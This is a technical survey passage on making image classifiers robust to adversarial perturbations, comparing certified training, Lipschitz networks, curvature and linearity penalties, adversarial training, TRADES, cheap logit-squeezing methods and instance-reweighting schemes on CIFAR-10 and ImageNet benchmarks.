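Interval bound propagation (IBP) gives almost no useful bounds for an ordinary network, because its intervals widen at every layer. Gowal and colleagues made the bounds useful by training the network on them. They assigned the correct class its lowest possible logit and every other class its highest, then minimised the cross-entropy of this worst case together with the ordinary loss. Training became unstable unless the allowed perturbation started at zero and grew slowly. Calculating the bounds takes about as much computation as two forward passes.

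Training a network with one certification method can make it easier to certify with that method than with a normally tighter one. Zhang and colleagues trained an MNIST network with IBP and tested it at ε = 0.3. IBP failed to certify 10.68% of the test images, while CROWN, normally the tighter method, failed on 65.26%. Training on linear relaxations did worse than IBP training at large perturbation budgets, and they conjecture that this is because it keeps the weights too small. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) also cites evidence that tighter relaxations do not necessarily train better networks. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) states that IBP is still at the core of all recent leading methods of certified training.

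Two newer methods loosen the training objective. SABR propagates a smaller box, centred on a point found by PGD, and MTL-IBP averages the IBP loss with the loss on a PGD perturbation. Neither training loss is a true upper bound, so the guarantee has to come from a separate verifier afterwards. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, retuned all four methods on CIFAR-10 and verified the results with up to 1,000 seconds per image. The table gives one of the best settings for each:

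| Training | Clean / certified, ε = 2/255 | Clean / certified, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 71.40% / 55.54% | 50.98% / 35.35% |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.33% / 60.94% | 52.47% / 34.41% |
| SABR | 81.96% / 64.11% | 54.93% / 34.96% |
| MTL-IBP | 79.87% / 64.54% | 54.18% / 35.27% |

At 8/255, the newer methods have barely improved on well-tuned IBP, and Gowal and colleagues had already certified 32.0% in 2018. These figures are somewhat optimistic because Kaulen and colleagues followed the field's habit of tuning on the test set. When they tuned on separate images, every method did worse at 2/255.

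For small ℓ∞ budgets, this approach certifies more images than Lipschitz networks do. An ℓ2 radius of 108/255 covers changes of about 1.95/255 to every value of a CIFAR-10 image. The best LipNeXt certifies 55.8% of images at that radius, using extra generated images and 512 million parameters. SABR and MTL-IBP certify about 64% at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 without generated images or such a large network. However, the ℓ2 guarantee also covers larger changes concentrated in a few pixels, which the ℓ∞ guarantee does not.

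### Where the lost accuracy goes

An ordinary network classifies about 95% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, well above most figures in these tables. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) show in *Pay attention to your loss* that for every ordinary classifier there is an equally accurate 1-Lipschitz function. Any ordinary network has some finite Lipschitz constant L, and dividing its logits by L makes it 1-Lipschitz without changing any prediction. They therefore reject the common explanation that the accuracy gap exists because 1-Lipschitz networks cannot represent complicated enough functions.

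They also trained a 1-Lipschitz network to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels, which it could only have memorised. They blame the standard loss for much of the poor accuracy in earlier work. Multiplying the logits by a constant called the temperature before computing cross-entropy lets the network fit the data more closely. With a suitable temperature, a small 1-Lipschitz network reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

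The argument settles what these networks can represent, but it does not make their certificates useful. For a network with a constant of 1,000, dividing by the constant shrinks a logit gap of 10 to 0.01, which gives a certified radius of 0.007. Béthune and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off, since the temperature that raises accuracy also reduces robustness.

Limited capacity and data explain part of the remaining loss of accuracy. On 400 ImageNet classes at radius 1, Hu and colleagues widened LipNeXt fourfold and raised clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. On CIFAR-10, the large LipNeXt certified fewer images than the small one at 72/255 and 108/255, which suggests that it had too little data for its size. Adding images from a diffusion model raised the large network's certified accuracy at 108/255 from 43.3% to 54.9%. Doubling the network again,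 to 512 million parameters, brought clean accuracy to 92.7%, close to that of an ordinary network.

Even large networks lose clean accuracy when they are trained to certify a larger radius. The two 2-billion-parameter LipNeXt networks have the same architecture and training images, but the one trained for a radius of 36/255 has 57.0% clean accuracy and the one trained for a radius of 1 has 41.0%. Both satisfy the 1-Lipschitz constraint, so the 16-point difference comes from the radius they were trained to certify. More data might narrow the difference, but progress would be slow. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy.

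## Flattening the loss around each input during training

A Lipschitz constraint limits how fast a network's outputs can change at every input. A more common approach leaves the architecture alone and changes the training objective so that the loss stays nearly constant close to each training image. It provides no certificate, so the evidence that it works is accuracy under attack. But on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the leading networks of this kind keep about 75% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the certified training methods of the previous section reach about 35% certified accuracy.

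The objectives differ mainly in which nearby points they use. Those that need the least compute use a random neighbour or the gradient at the image itself. Searching for the worst-case neighbour at every training step takes the most compute.

### Random neighbours

Zheng, Song and colleagues (2016), in *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training*, started from a practical problem. A leading classifier gave the class "fox" a score of 27% in one video frame and 63% in the next, although the two frames looked the same. Their remedy, stability training, minimises

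L₀(x) + α · D( f(x), f(x′) ), where x′ = x + Gaussian noise

L₀ is the ordinary loss on the clean image, D measures how much the network's output differs between the two copies, and α sets the weight of that difference. For classification, D is the cross-entropy between the two lists of probabilities.

In stability training, the network learns the task from clean images alone, and the noisy copy only has to produce a similar output. Gaussian augmentation instead trains the network to give the noisy copy the right label. Zheng and colleagues found that this made a network underfit. On an image-ranking task, its score fell from 7,312 without noise to 5,065 with σ = 0.2. Stability training requires one more forward pass per image, but they reduced the extra computation by adding the stability term only at the end of training and updating only the last layers.

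The method was designed to handle distortions from JPEG compression, resizing and cropping. It is a weak defence against an attacker because the Gaussian noise it uses almost never points in the few directions that sharply increase the loss.

### The slope at the image

An input-gradient penalty uses the slope of the loss instead of random samples:

J(x) + λ · ‖∇ₓJ(x)‖²

J is the loss and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Each update with the penalty needs one backward pass to find the gradient and another to work out how the network's weights affect it. Training with noise has a similar effect indirectly.

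If the loss were linear near the image, the worst perturbation within an ℓ∞ budget would raise it by exactly ε times the ℓ1 norm of this gradient, and the penalty would work as well as searching for that perturbation. But cross-entropy is nonlinear even when the logits are linear. The two-class example from earlier had a logit gap of 4 and a gradient gap of 200. The loss gradient is the negative gradient of the logit gap times the probability of the wrong class, which is 1.8% here. Its ℓ1 norm is therefore only 3.6, and by a linear estimate, a budget of 8/255 raises the loss from 0.02 to 0.13. If the logits are linear, the loss actually rises to 2.4, and the predicted class changes.

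A network can also avoid the penalty by enlarging its logits, as it can with noise training. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) observe in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* that earlier gradient penalties had either shown no significant robustness on complex data sets or not been tested against extensive attacks.

### Curvature before and after adversarial training

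Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proposed penalising curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. For a CIFAR-10 image, the second derivatives of the loss form a matrix with 3,072 rows and columns, called the Hessian. Its eigenvalues give the curvature in 3,072 perpendicular directions. They estimated these eigenvalues at 100 test images for a trained ResNet-18, before and after another 20 epochs of training on DeepFool perturbations. A few eigenvalues were very large in the original network, and the extra training greatly reduced them.

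The effect also appears in how much an attacker gains from taking more steps. These are accuracies with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255:

| Attack | Original network | After adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| DeepFool | 11.0% | 57.5% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 0.5% | 57.2% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.2% | 56.9% |

In the original network, the gradient changes direction as the attacker perturbs the input, so recomputing it over several steps works far better than taking a single step. After fine-tuning, the loss is nearly linear around each input, and one step is nearly as effective as twenty.

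A bound supports the link between curvature and robustness. Suppose that a quadratic function describes the loss near the image. Let c be the rise in loss that changes the prediction, ‖g‖ the ℓ2 norm of the gradient, and ν the largest eigenvalue. The smallest successful perturbation then has an ℓ2 length of at least

(‖g‖ / ν) · ( √(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1 )

With ‖g‖ = c = 1, this distance is 1 when the curvature ν is close to zero, 0.5 when ν = 4 and 0.33 when ν = 12. The bound is exact if the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature. On CIFAR-10, the cosine between the two directions averaged 0.43 before fine-tuning and 0.90 after, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions.

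Their method, curvature regularisation or CURE, adds the penalty

γ · ‖∇J(x + hz) − ∇J(x)‖²

where z is a vector of length 1 along the signs of the gradient, h is a step size and γ is a weight. The penalty compares the slope at the image with the slope a short distance away. They test only the gradient's direction because curvature tends to be high there, and testing thousands of directions would take too long. The penalty takes two backward passes, against about ten for a strong attack, and they applied it for only 20 epochs to a network that had already finished ordinary training.

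| Network and test | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean images | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, under PGD | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet-28-10, clean images | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet-28-10, under PGD | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

These figures use 20 PGD steps and the full budget of 8/255. A WideResNet is a residual network with extra-wide layers, and the two numbers in its name give its depth and width. CURE has held up well in later testing. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, and their attacks lowered the two CURE scores to 33.7% and 38.5%. The same attacks lowered the score of the network of Mądry and colleagues by a similar amount, from 47.0% to 44.0%. Lower curvature therefore gave real robustness to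 networks that had never trained on the loss at a perturbed image.

### Whether low curvature is enough

Low curvature at the image itself is not enough to make a network robust. In the two-class example, the slope and curvature at the image predict a loss of 0.48 under attack, which would leave the right class with a probability of 62%, but the actual loss is 2.4. The prediction is too low because most of the curvature lies further from the image, where the network is no longer confident.

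A stronger condition is that the loss stays close to a straight line over the whole budget. Qin and colleagues (2019) measured the largest departure from that line:

γ(x) = max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of | J(x + δ) − J(x) − δ · ∇J(x) |

The local linearity penalty adds λγ(x) + μ|δ* · ∇J(x)| to the training loss, where γ(x) is the largest gap between the loss J and its linear approximation over the allowed perturbations of x, δ* is the perturbation that produces this gap, and λ and μ are weights. The first term makes the loss closer to linear around x, and the second makes the linear approximation less steep in the direction of δ*.

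Straightness does most of the work, because cross-entropy can't be negative. If moving by δ raises the loss along the line, moving by −δ lowers it by the same amount, and the true loss there must still be at least zero. Ignoring the limits on pixel values, it follows that

J(x + δ) ≤ 2J(x) + 2γ(x)

A prediction is certainly right if its loss is below 0.69, because the correct class then has a probability above one half. If the loss were linear within the perturbation budget, any image that the network classified correctly with more than 71% confidence would be safe. With γ = 0.1, the required confidence rises to 78%.

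Low curvature is enough if it holds in every direction, across the entire budget, at an image where the loss is low. CURE checks only one direction and one distance, which may be why it trails adversarial training. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that it trails because their quadratic analysis misses higher-order effects or because they chose poor settings for γ and h. The stronger condition saves less computation, since finding the largest departure from linearity requires a search by gradient steps. Trained to meet this condition, the network of Qin and colleagues had 86.3% clean accuracy and 52.8% accuracy under AutoAttack. Of the 49 deterministic models that Croce and Hein tested, it was the only one whose published score AutoAttack did not lower.

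### The worst neighbour

TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, keeps the form of stability training but replaces the random neighbour with the worst one:

J(x) + β · max over ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε of KL( f(x) ‖ f(x′) )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one list of probabilities is from another. The objective follows from splitting the errors under attack into two groups. The network misclassifies some images even when nobody has perturbed them, and J(x) penalises those errors. It classifies others correctly, but they lie within ε of a decision boundary, and the divergence term pushes the boundary away from them. The weight β sets the balance between the two terms.

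Adversarial training drops the clean loss altogether and minimises the loss at the worst neighbour:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The maximum inside the brackets is an attack on the current network, and the minimum outside is ordinary training on its results. With the CIFAR-10 settings of Mądry and colleagues, one training step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of images, with the usual random crops and flips.
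2. Run the inner loop, a PGD attack on the current network: hold the weights fixed, start each image at a random point within the 8/255 budget, and take seven steps of 2/255.
3. Compute the loss on the perturbed images with their original labels, and update the weights to lower it.
4. Discard the perturbed images. The next time these photographs come up, the attack starts again against the new weights.

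Step 3 treats the perturbation as fixed, although it depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the perturbation exactly maximises the loss, because the gradient computed this way still gives a descent direction for the worst-case loss. The theorem also assumes a smooth function, but a ReLU network is not smooth, and a seven-step attack only approximates the maximum. Mądry and colleagues relied instead on the observation that the loss under attack fell steadily throughout training.

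The inner loop takes up nearly all the computation. Each update requires seven forward and backward passes for the attack steps and one for the update itself, so the 80,000 updates used to train their network took as much computation as 640,000 ordinary ones. TRADES needs a similar loop, often with ten steps.

PGD adversarial training and TRADES give similar results. In *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a ResNet-18 reached 82.9% clean accuracy and 46.7% under AutoAttack with PGD adversarial training, and 79.7% and 47.6% with TRADES. A higher β normally increases robustness and lowers clean accuracy, but not always. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) raised β from 2 to 6 on a network with abundant training images, and clean accuracy fell by 2.1 points and robust accuracy by half a point.

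### How adversarial training fails

The obvious way to reduce computation is to take one inner step instead of seven. Mądry and colleagues found that this works for small perturbations, where the loss is close enough to linear that FGSM finds nearly the same point as PGD. At 8/255, however, training with one step left their network with no accuracy against PGD.

Wong, Rice and Kolter revived one-step training in 2020 by starting FGSM from a random point within the budget. Their network scored 43.2% when Croce and Hein tested it, less than a point below the seven-step network of Mądry and colleagues. But in one-step training, accuracy against PGD can climb for many epochs and then drop to around zero within a single epoch, while accuracy against FGSM stays high. This happens because the loss curves in a way that makes the single step land on points the network already classifies correctly,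 so further training does not correct the problem. Practitioners therefore run PGD on a few held-out images during training and stop when the two accuracies diverge.

CURE uses the same single direction as FGSM but doesn't fail in this way, probably because its objective penalises curvature in the loss along the gradient. Without that penalty, a network can use this curvature to make FGSM attacks fail without becoming robust.

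Multi-step training has a slower problem, known as robust overfitting. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed that an adversarially trained network's robust accuracy on test images peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate and then declines, even as its robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. Ordinary networks usually keep improving on test images, or at least don't get worse, when training continues long after they fit the training set. The paper's main remedy was to keep the best intermediate version of the network. With this and a wide network, plain PGD training scored 53.4% in the tests by Croce and Hein, ahead of many published refinements.

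Early stopping is now routine. For example, Wang and colleagues report results for each network from the point in training where it performed best against ten-step PGD. More training images also help. Wu and colleagues, who had 50 million generated images, used the version from the end of training.

### Logit squeezing and label smoothing

The inner loop takes a lot of compute, which makes substitutes attractive. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) proposed penalising differences between the logits of paired images. One version pairs each clean image with its adversarial copy, and another pairs clean images only. They also introduced logit squeezing, which needs no attack. They reported that adversarial pairing raised accuracy under white-box PGD on ImageNet from 1.5% to 27.9%. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye soon reduced the accuracy of one such ImageNet model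 to 0.6%.

Shafahi and colleagues then made the strongest case for the cheap methods, which they used to imitate the smaller logits of adversarially trained networks. Logit squeezing adds β‖z‖ to the loss, where z holds the logits of the whole batch. Label smoothing replaces the target of 1 for the right class with

1 − α + α/K

and gives each of the other classes α/K, where K is the number of classes. They used both aggressively. With α = 0.95 and ten classes, the right class has a target probability of 14.5% and every other class 9.5%, which corresponds to a logit gap of just 0.42.

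On its own, neither method resisted a white-box attack. On MNIST, networks with label smoothing or logit squeezing but no noise scored 0% under PGD. Combined with Gaussian noise, both appeared to work very well. These are the CIFAR-10 results with noise of σ = 30/255, under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255:

| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD on the loss | PGD on the logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit squeezing, β = 10 | 90.5% | 52.3% | 49.7% |
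| Label smoothing, α = 0.95 | 90.7% | 53.9% | 40.7% |
| Adversarial training | 87.3% | 45.8% | 46.9% |

This is the basis for the claim that flattening the loss gives about 50% white-box accuracy, compared with about 47% for adversarial training, and that it achieves better clean accuracy without using adversarial examples.

The same paper contains reasons for doubt. The label-smoothed network lost 13 points of accuracy when the attack targeted the logits instead of the loss. The squeezed network's accuracy was 72% under one-step FGSM, 20 points higher than under PGD, although the two should be close if the loss is truly flat. When Shafahi and colleagues raised the number of PGD steps to 1,000, the squeezed network's accuracy fell to 40.9%. They conceded that it was less robust than the adversarially trained network under such attacks, but still argued that its loss landscape was not convoluted,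 based on plots along two random directions around eight images.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, had already shown how misleading such scores can be. They trained their own networks with Kannan and colleagues' methods, including the Gaussian noise, and searched for the PGD settings that did most damage. They used larger steps, more of them, and up to 10,000 random starting points per image. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, later did something similar for label smoothing with α = 0.9 and no noise. Each team attacked an adversarially trained network in the same way for comparison:

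| Cheap method | Standard PGD | Strongest attack | Adversarial training, same two attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit squeezing, MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 70.6% | 5.0% | 95.2%, then 88.0% |
| Logit squeezing, CIFAR-10, ε = 16/255 | 27.0% | 1.7% | 16.0%, then 6.7% |
| Label smoothing, CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 74.8% | 0.15% | 51.2%, then 49.1% |

On CIFAR-10, both low-compute methods were more robust than adversarial training under standard PGD but less robust under the stronger attack. Mosbach and colleagues plotted their networks' loss around the inputs and found many local peaks, where an attack that follows the gradient gets stuck. For some images, the attack succeeded from only a few starting points. A gradient-free attack with a single start also failed to expose the problem, leaving the squeezed network with 54.1% accuracy on MNIST.

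Even the results under ordinary PGD gave reason to doubt the label-smoothed network's robustness. Its accuracy rose from 64.0% to 74.8% when Fu and colleagues replaced ten attack steps with twenty smaller ones. A more thorough attack should never do worse, so the small steps must have been misdirecting it. The attack that broke the network almost completely used the same step size but chose starting points that made the logits as varied as possible.

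None of these re-tests used the networks that Shafahi and colleagues trained, which were larger and had a much heavier squeezing penalty, so the 1.7% figure doesn't carry over to them. But Shafahi and colleagues' own best attack already cut accuracy to 40.9%, which is below the 44.0% that the network of Mądry and colleagues keeps under AutoAttack. The true accuracy under attack can't be higher than 40.9%, and is probably a good deal lower given what stronger attacks did to similar networks. The linear formula explains part of the problem. To resist a budget of 8/255 with a logit gap of 0.42, a network needs a gradient gap below about 13 everywhere within the budget, but training on clean and noisy images limits the slope only at those images.

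Similar effects can appear in defences that do use attacks during training. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022), a study of attacks that cope with masked gradients, includes a deliberately constructed example. It combines one-step adversarial training with a large random start and label smoothing, and scores well only because it masks gradients. In *Imbalanced Gradients*, Ma, Huang and Bailey (2020) found a subtler fault in 6 of 17 defences. The attack's objective is the difference between two logits, and the gradient of one logit can outweigh that of the other and send the attack in a poor direction.

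Moderate label smoothing can help in full adversarial training, but the effect of stronger smoothing depends on the network. When Wu and colleagues trained a vision transformer with TRADES and varied the smoothing parameter α from 0 to 0.4, accuracy under AutoAttack stayed between 70.5% and 71.1%. They cite earlier work in which values of 0.3 to 0.4 made WideResNets perform worse.

### Where robust accuracy stands

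The usual reference is RobustBench, a public leaderboard of AutoAttack scores. According to Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, a July 2026 survey of its 186 adversarially trained models, the newest entry dates from 2024. The table adds the best network of Wu and colleagues:

| Network | Data set and ℓ∞ budget | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% |
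| Vision transformer, ViT-L/2 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 95.8% | 75.0% |
| MeanSparse WideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| MeanSparse Swin-L | ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% |

MeanSparse slightly modifies a trained network to suppress minor variations in its internal features. The ImageNet score is for half the perturbation budget usually used on CIFAR-10, so the two scores are not comparable.

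Most of the progress on CIFAR-10 since 2018 has come from data and computation. With only the 50,000 real training images, a WideResNet-28-10 reaches 51.0% accuracy under AutoAttack in the 2026 tests by Wang and colleagues. The same architecture reached 67.3% in 2023 with 20 million extra images from a diffusion model. No change of training objective covered in this section has had as large an effect. Wu and colleagues measured the effect of generated images directly on a smaller transformer. Trained on real images alone, it had 77.2% clean accuracy and 56.9% accuracy under 40-step PGD. When generated images made up nine tenths of the mix, these figures rose to 94.4% and 73.8%.

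The top-performing networks take a lot of data and computing to train. The ViT-L/2 has 302 million parameters and was trained for 10,000 epochs with 50 million generated images on a TPU v4-256, a cluster of Google's AI processors. If an epoch means 50,000 images, the size of the real training set, this comes to about 490,000 updates and 43 hours at the reported speed. Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) used 300 million generated images to train a WideResNet-94-16 to 73.7%. The network that Mądry and colleagues began this line of work with was trained for 80,000 updates on the real images alone.

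### The price in clean accuracy

Papers on robust networks rarely mention how accurate an ordinary network would be. Bunzel supplies the missing comparison, in percentage points of clean accuracy lost on average:

| Data set and budget | Loss against the same or a similar architecture | Loss against the best ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 3.5 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 7.6 | 12.0 |
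| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 8.5 | 17.9 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 17.5 | 29.5 |

The first column of losses better measures how much accuracy networks lose by being made robust, because the second also reflects differences in architecture and data. For example, the best ordinary ImageNet network, at 91.0%, was trained on billions of outside images, although the benchmark also lists it among the networks without extra data. However, about half of the matches in the first column use a related architecture instead of the same one. Restricting the comparison to exact matches lowers the CIFAR-100 loss from 17.5 to 14.0 points and changes the others by half a point or less.

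The loss of clean accuracy has become smaller over time. The average clean accuracy of new ImageNet entries rose from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024. On CIFAR-10, the ViT-L/2 of Wu and colleagues is within a quarter of a percentage point of an ordinary WideResNet-28-10, which reaches 96.0%. But the ViT-L/2 is much larger and was trained on far more data, and the best ordinary network reaches 99.5%.

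### Whether the trade-off is inherent

Tsipras and colleagues argue in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019) that some loss of accuracy is unavoidable, and construct a classification problem to prove it. One strong feature agrees with the class in, say, 95% of inputs, while many weak features are each very slightly correlated with the class. Together, the weak features identify the class almost perfectly, but an attacker can reverse all of their correlations without exceeding the perturbation budget.

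The perturbed input then looks just like a genuine member of the other class whose strong feature is misleading. A classifier that gets those inputs right must get the perturbed one wrong. In this example, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, while one that uses only the strong feature has 95% clean and robust accuracy.

The proof shows that such problems exist, but not whether classifying photographs is one of them. Yang and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the distance between CIFAR-10 images of different classes. Even the closest pair in the training set differs by about 0.21 in the ℓ∞ norm, nearly seven times the usual budget of 8/255. Neighbourhoods of that radius around images of different classes therefore don't overlap, so some function classifies all of them correctly and stably. This removes the strongest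 reason to think the trade-off is inherent on CIFAR-10 at this budget, though it doesn't show that a network can learn such a function from 50,000 examples.

Pang and colleagues (2022) attribute the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy partly to the training objective. Adversarial training teaches the network to give the same answer throughout each input's neighbourhood, even where the true class probabilities change, and they argue that a better definition of robust error would reconcile the two goals. Wang and colleagues picked out the training images that an attack could flip with a tenth of the perturbation budget, and weakened the perturbations used on those images. Robust accuracy hardly changed, and clean accuracy improved with a suitable choice of strength, so adversarial training gives up some clean accuracy without gaining robustness. Weakening the perturbations on all the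 other images instead badly damaged robustness.

The gains from acting on this are small so far. Wang and colleagues' full method, which also adds a consistency penalty, raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.9% to 83.7% on clean images and from 46.7% to 47.9% under AutoAttack. Generated data has raised both scores by far more, which suggests that much of the present loss in accuracy comes from having too few examples. However, generated data has not closed the gap on CIFAR-100, where the most robust network still trails an ordinary network of similar architecture by 20 points.

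## Finding and strengthening weak points

PGD adversarial training and TRADES give every training image the same perturbation budget and weight. Some defences instead measure where a network is most fragile and focus on strengthening those points. Zantedeschi and colleagues wrote in 2017 about reinforcing weak points, but they applied noise and bounded activations uniformly across images and units.

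The argument for unequal effort has four premises:

1. Fragility is unevenly spread across images, classes and units.
2. The defender can find the most fragile ones.
3. Effort spent on them raises robustness more than the same effort spread evenly.
4. The attacker can't simply switch to the next weakest place.

### Evidence for unequal effort

Some images are more fragile than others. In *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*, Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022) trained a network adversarially on CIFAR-10, attacked each training image and recorded the remaining logit gap. The gaps formed two groups, one well above zero and one close to it.

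In *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020) tested how much the fragile images matter. They trained a small network adversarially and picked out the 13% of training images that it got wrong even without a perturbation, and an equal number that it got right. Robust accuracy fell drastically when they retrained the network with the misclassified images left unperturbed, but only slightly when they left the other group unperturbed instead.

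The strength of the attack on the misclassified images mattered much less. Replacing ten-step PGD with one-step FGSM on those images barely changed robust accuracy, whereas the same replacement on the correctly classified group lowered it. Similarly, in the *Robust Alignment* experiments described earlier, using weaker perturbations on the most easily flipped images hardly affected robustness. The most fragile images therefore need some perturbation during training, but a defender gains little by attacking them harder. Adding a loss term that penalises differences between the clean and perturbed predictions worked better. It improved robustness for either group, and the improvement was larger for the misclassified images.

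The fourth premise is the hardest to satisfy. Suppose the nearest boundaries around an image are 2/255, 5/255 and 12/255 away, each leading to a different wrong class. If training pushes the first boundary out to 10/255, an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can still cross the second. A similar problem can arise between images, because a network with limited capacity may move the boundary away from one group of images by letting it come closer to another.

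### Enlarging the smallest distances

Yan, Guo and Zhang (2018), in *Deep Defense*, estimated each image's distance to a wrong answer with DeepFool and trained the network to increase it. For a two-class network whose answer depends on the sign of f(x), each DeepFool step is

r = −f(x) · ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖₂²

The sum of the steps is the perturbation Δ. Yan and colleagues wrote this calculation as a second network that shares the classifier's weights, so that training could adjust the weights to change the length of Δ. They added two penalties to the ordinary loss:

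λ Σ exp( −c‖Δ‖/‖x‖ ) over correctly classified images, and λ Σ exp( d‖Δ‖/‖x‖ ) over misclassified images

The constants λ, c and d are positive. The penalty falls as the distance grows if the image is correctly classified, and as the distance shrinks if the image is misclassified, since crossing the boundary may then lead to the right class.

The exponential penalty concentrates training on fragile images. With c = 50, it pushes about seven times as hard to enlarge a relative distance of 0.01 as to enlarge one of 0.05. When Yan and colleagues tried a linear penalty instead, a few very robust images dominated it and the fragile ones improved too little.

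On CIFAR-10, the mean relative DeepFool perturbation rose from 0.042 to 0.056 for one network and from 0.026 to 0.053 for a smaller one. Clean accuracy rose slightly in both. But the tests used only DeepFool, which the networks had trained against, and one-step FGSM. Networks can resist both attacks and still fail against PGD.

Max-margin adversarial training (MMA) uses a stronger search. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, objected that a fixed budget is too large for some images and too small for others. If the budget exceeds an image's current distance to the boundary, adversarial training raises only an upper bound on that distance, which doesn't guarantee that the distance itself grows. MMA therefore gives each image its own budget and minimises

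Σ max( 0, d_max − d(x) ) over correctly classified images + β Σ J(x) over misclassified images

where d(x) is the distance to the boundary, d_max is a limit beyond which an image gets no further attention, J is the ordinary loss and β sets the balance. To estimate d(x), the method runs PGD once and then searches along the direction it found for the point where the prediction changes. Ding and colleagues proved that lowering the loss at the nearest such point, with a suitable step size, increases the distance.

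The proof applies to the true nearest point, which PGD may miss. Kanai and colleagues tested an MMA-trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using AutoAttack at 8/255. It kept 37.2% accuracy, compared with 48.0% after plain adversarial training, though its clean accuracy was higher, at 85.5% against 81.6%. Part of the difference arises because MMA is designed to increase the average distance rather than accuracy at one budget. Kanai and colleagues also found that MMA doesn't necessarily increase logit gaps.

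### Three ways to weight a batch

A simpler approach keeps the usual perturbation budget and gives fragile images more weight in the loss. MART, the method that Wang, Zou and colleagues built on their experiment, leaves the main adversarial loss unweighted and adds

λ · KL( f(x) ‖ f(x′) ) · (1 − p_y(x))

Here x′ is the perturbed image, and p_y(x) is the probability that the network assigns to the right class on the clean image. MART takes its stability term from TRADES but gives it little weight on images that the network already classifies confidently and correctly. It also adds a term to the main loss that penalises a high probability for the most likely wrong class.

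Geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training, or GAIRAT, weights the main loss itself. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training*, observed that networks large enough to memorise clean images still failed to fit perturbed ones within 100 epochs. They concluded that limited capacity should go to images near the boundary. They estimated an image's distance by κ, the number of PGD steps needed to make the network misclassify it, up to a maximum of K. The weight is

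w = ½ · ( 1 + tanh( λ + 5(1 − 2κ/K) ) )

where λ sets the value of κ at which the weight drops, and a larger λ moves the drop to a higher κ. The method then rescales the weights so that they average 1. It applies them only after an initial period of ordinary adversarial training, because early distances mean little.

MAIL, from Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, replaces the step count with a probability margin. This is the right class's probability minus the highest rival's, usually measured on the perturbed image. The weight before rescaling is

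w = 1 / ( 1 + exp( γ(margin − β) ) )

where γ sets how sharply the weight falls and β sets where it falls. They used γ = 10 and β = −0.5 with plain adversarial training, and γ = 2 and β = 0 with TRADES.

The table applies these formulas to three invented images, with K = 10 and λ = 0 for GAIRAT. The GAIRAT and MAIL weights average 1 over the batch.

| | Fragile image | Middling image | Safe image |
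|---|---|---|---|
| Right class's probability, clean | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| PGD steps needed, κ | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Probability margin after attack | −0.6 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| MART, weight on the stability term only | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| GAIRAT | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.0001 |
| MAIL with plain adversarial training | 2.82 | 0.18 | 0.001 |
| MAIL with TRADES | 1.34 | 1.04 | 0.62 |

GAIRAT doubles the fragile image's weight and almost removes the safe image from the batch. MAIL with plain adversarial training goes even further, giving the fragile image 94% of the total weight. MAIL with TRADES spreads the weight much more evenly. It also weights only the stability term, so every image still contributes fully to the clean loss.

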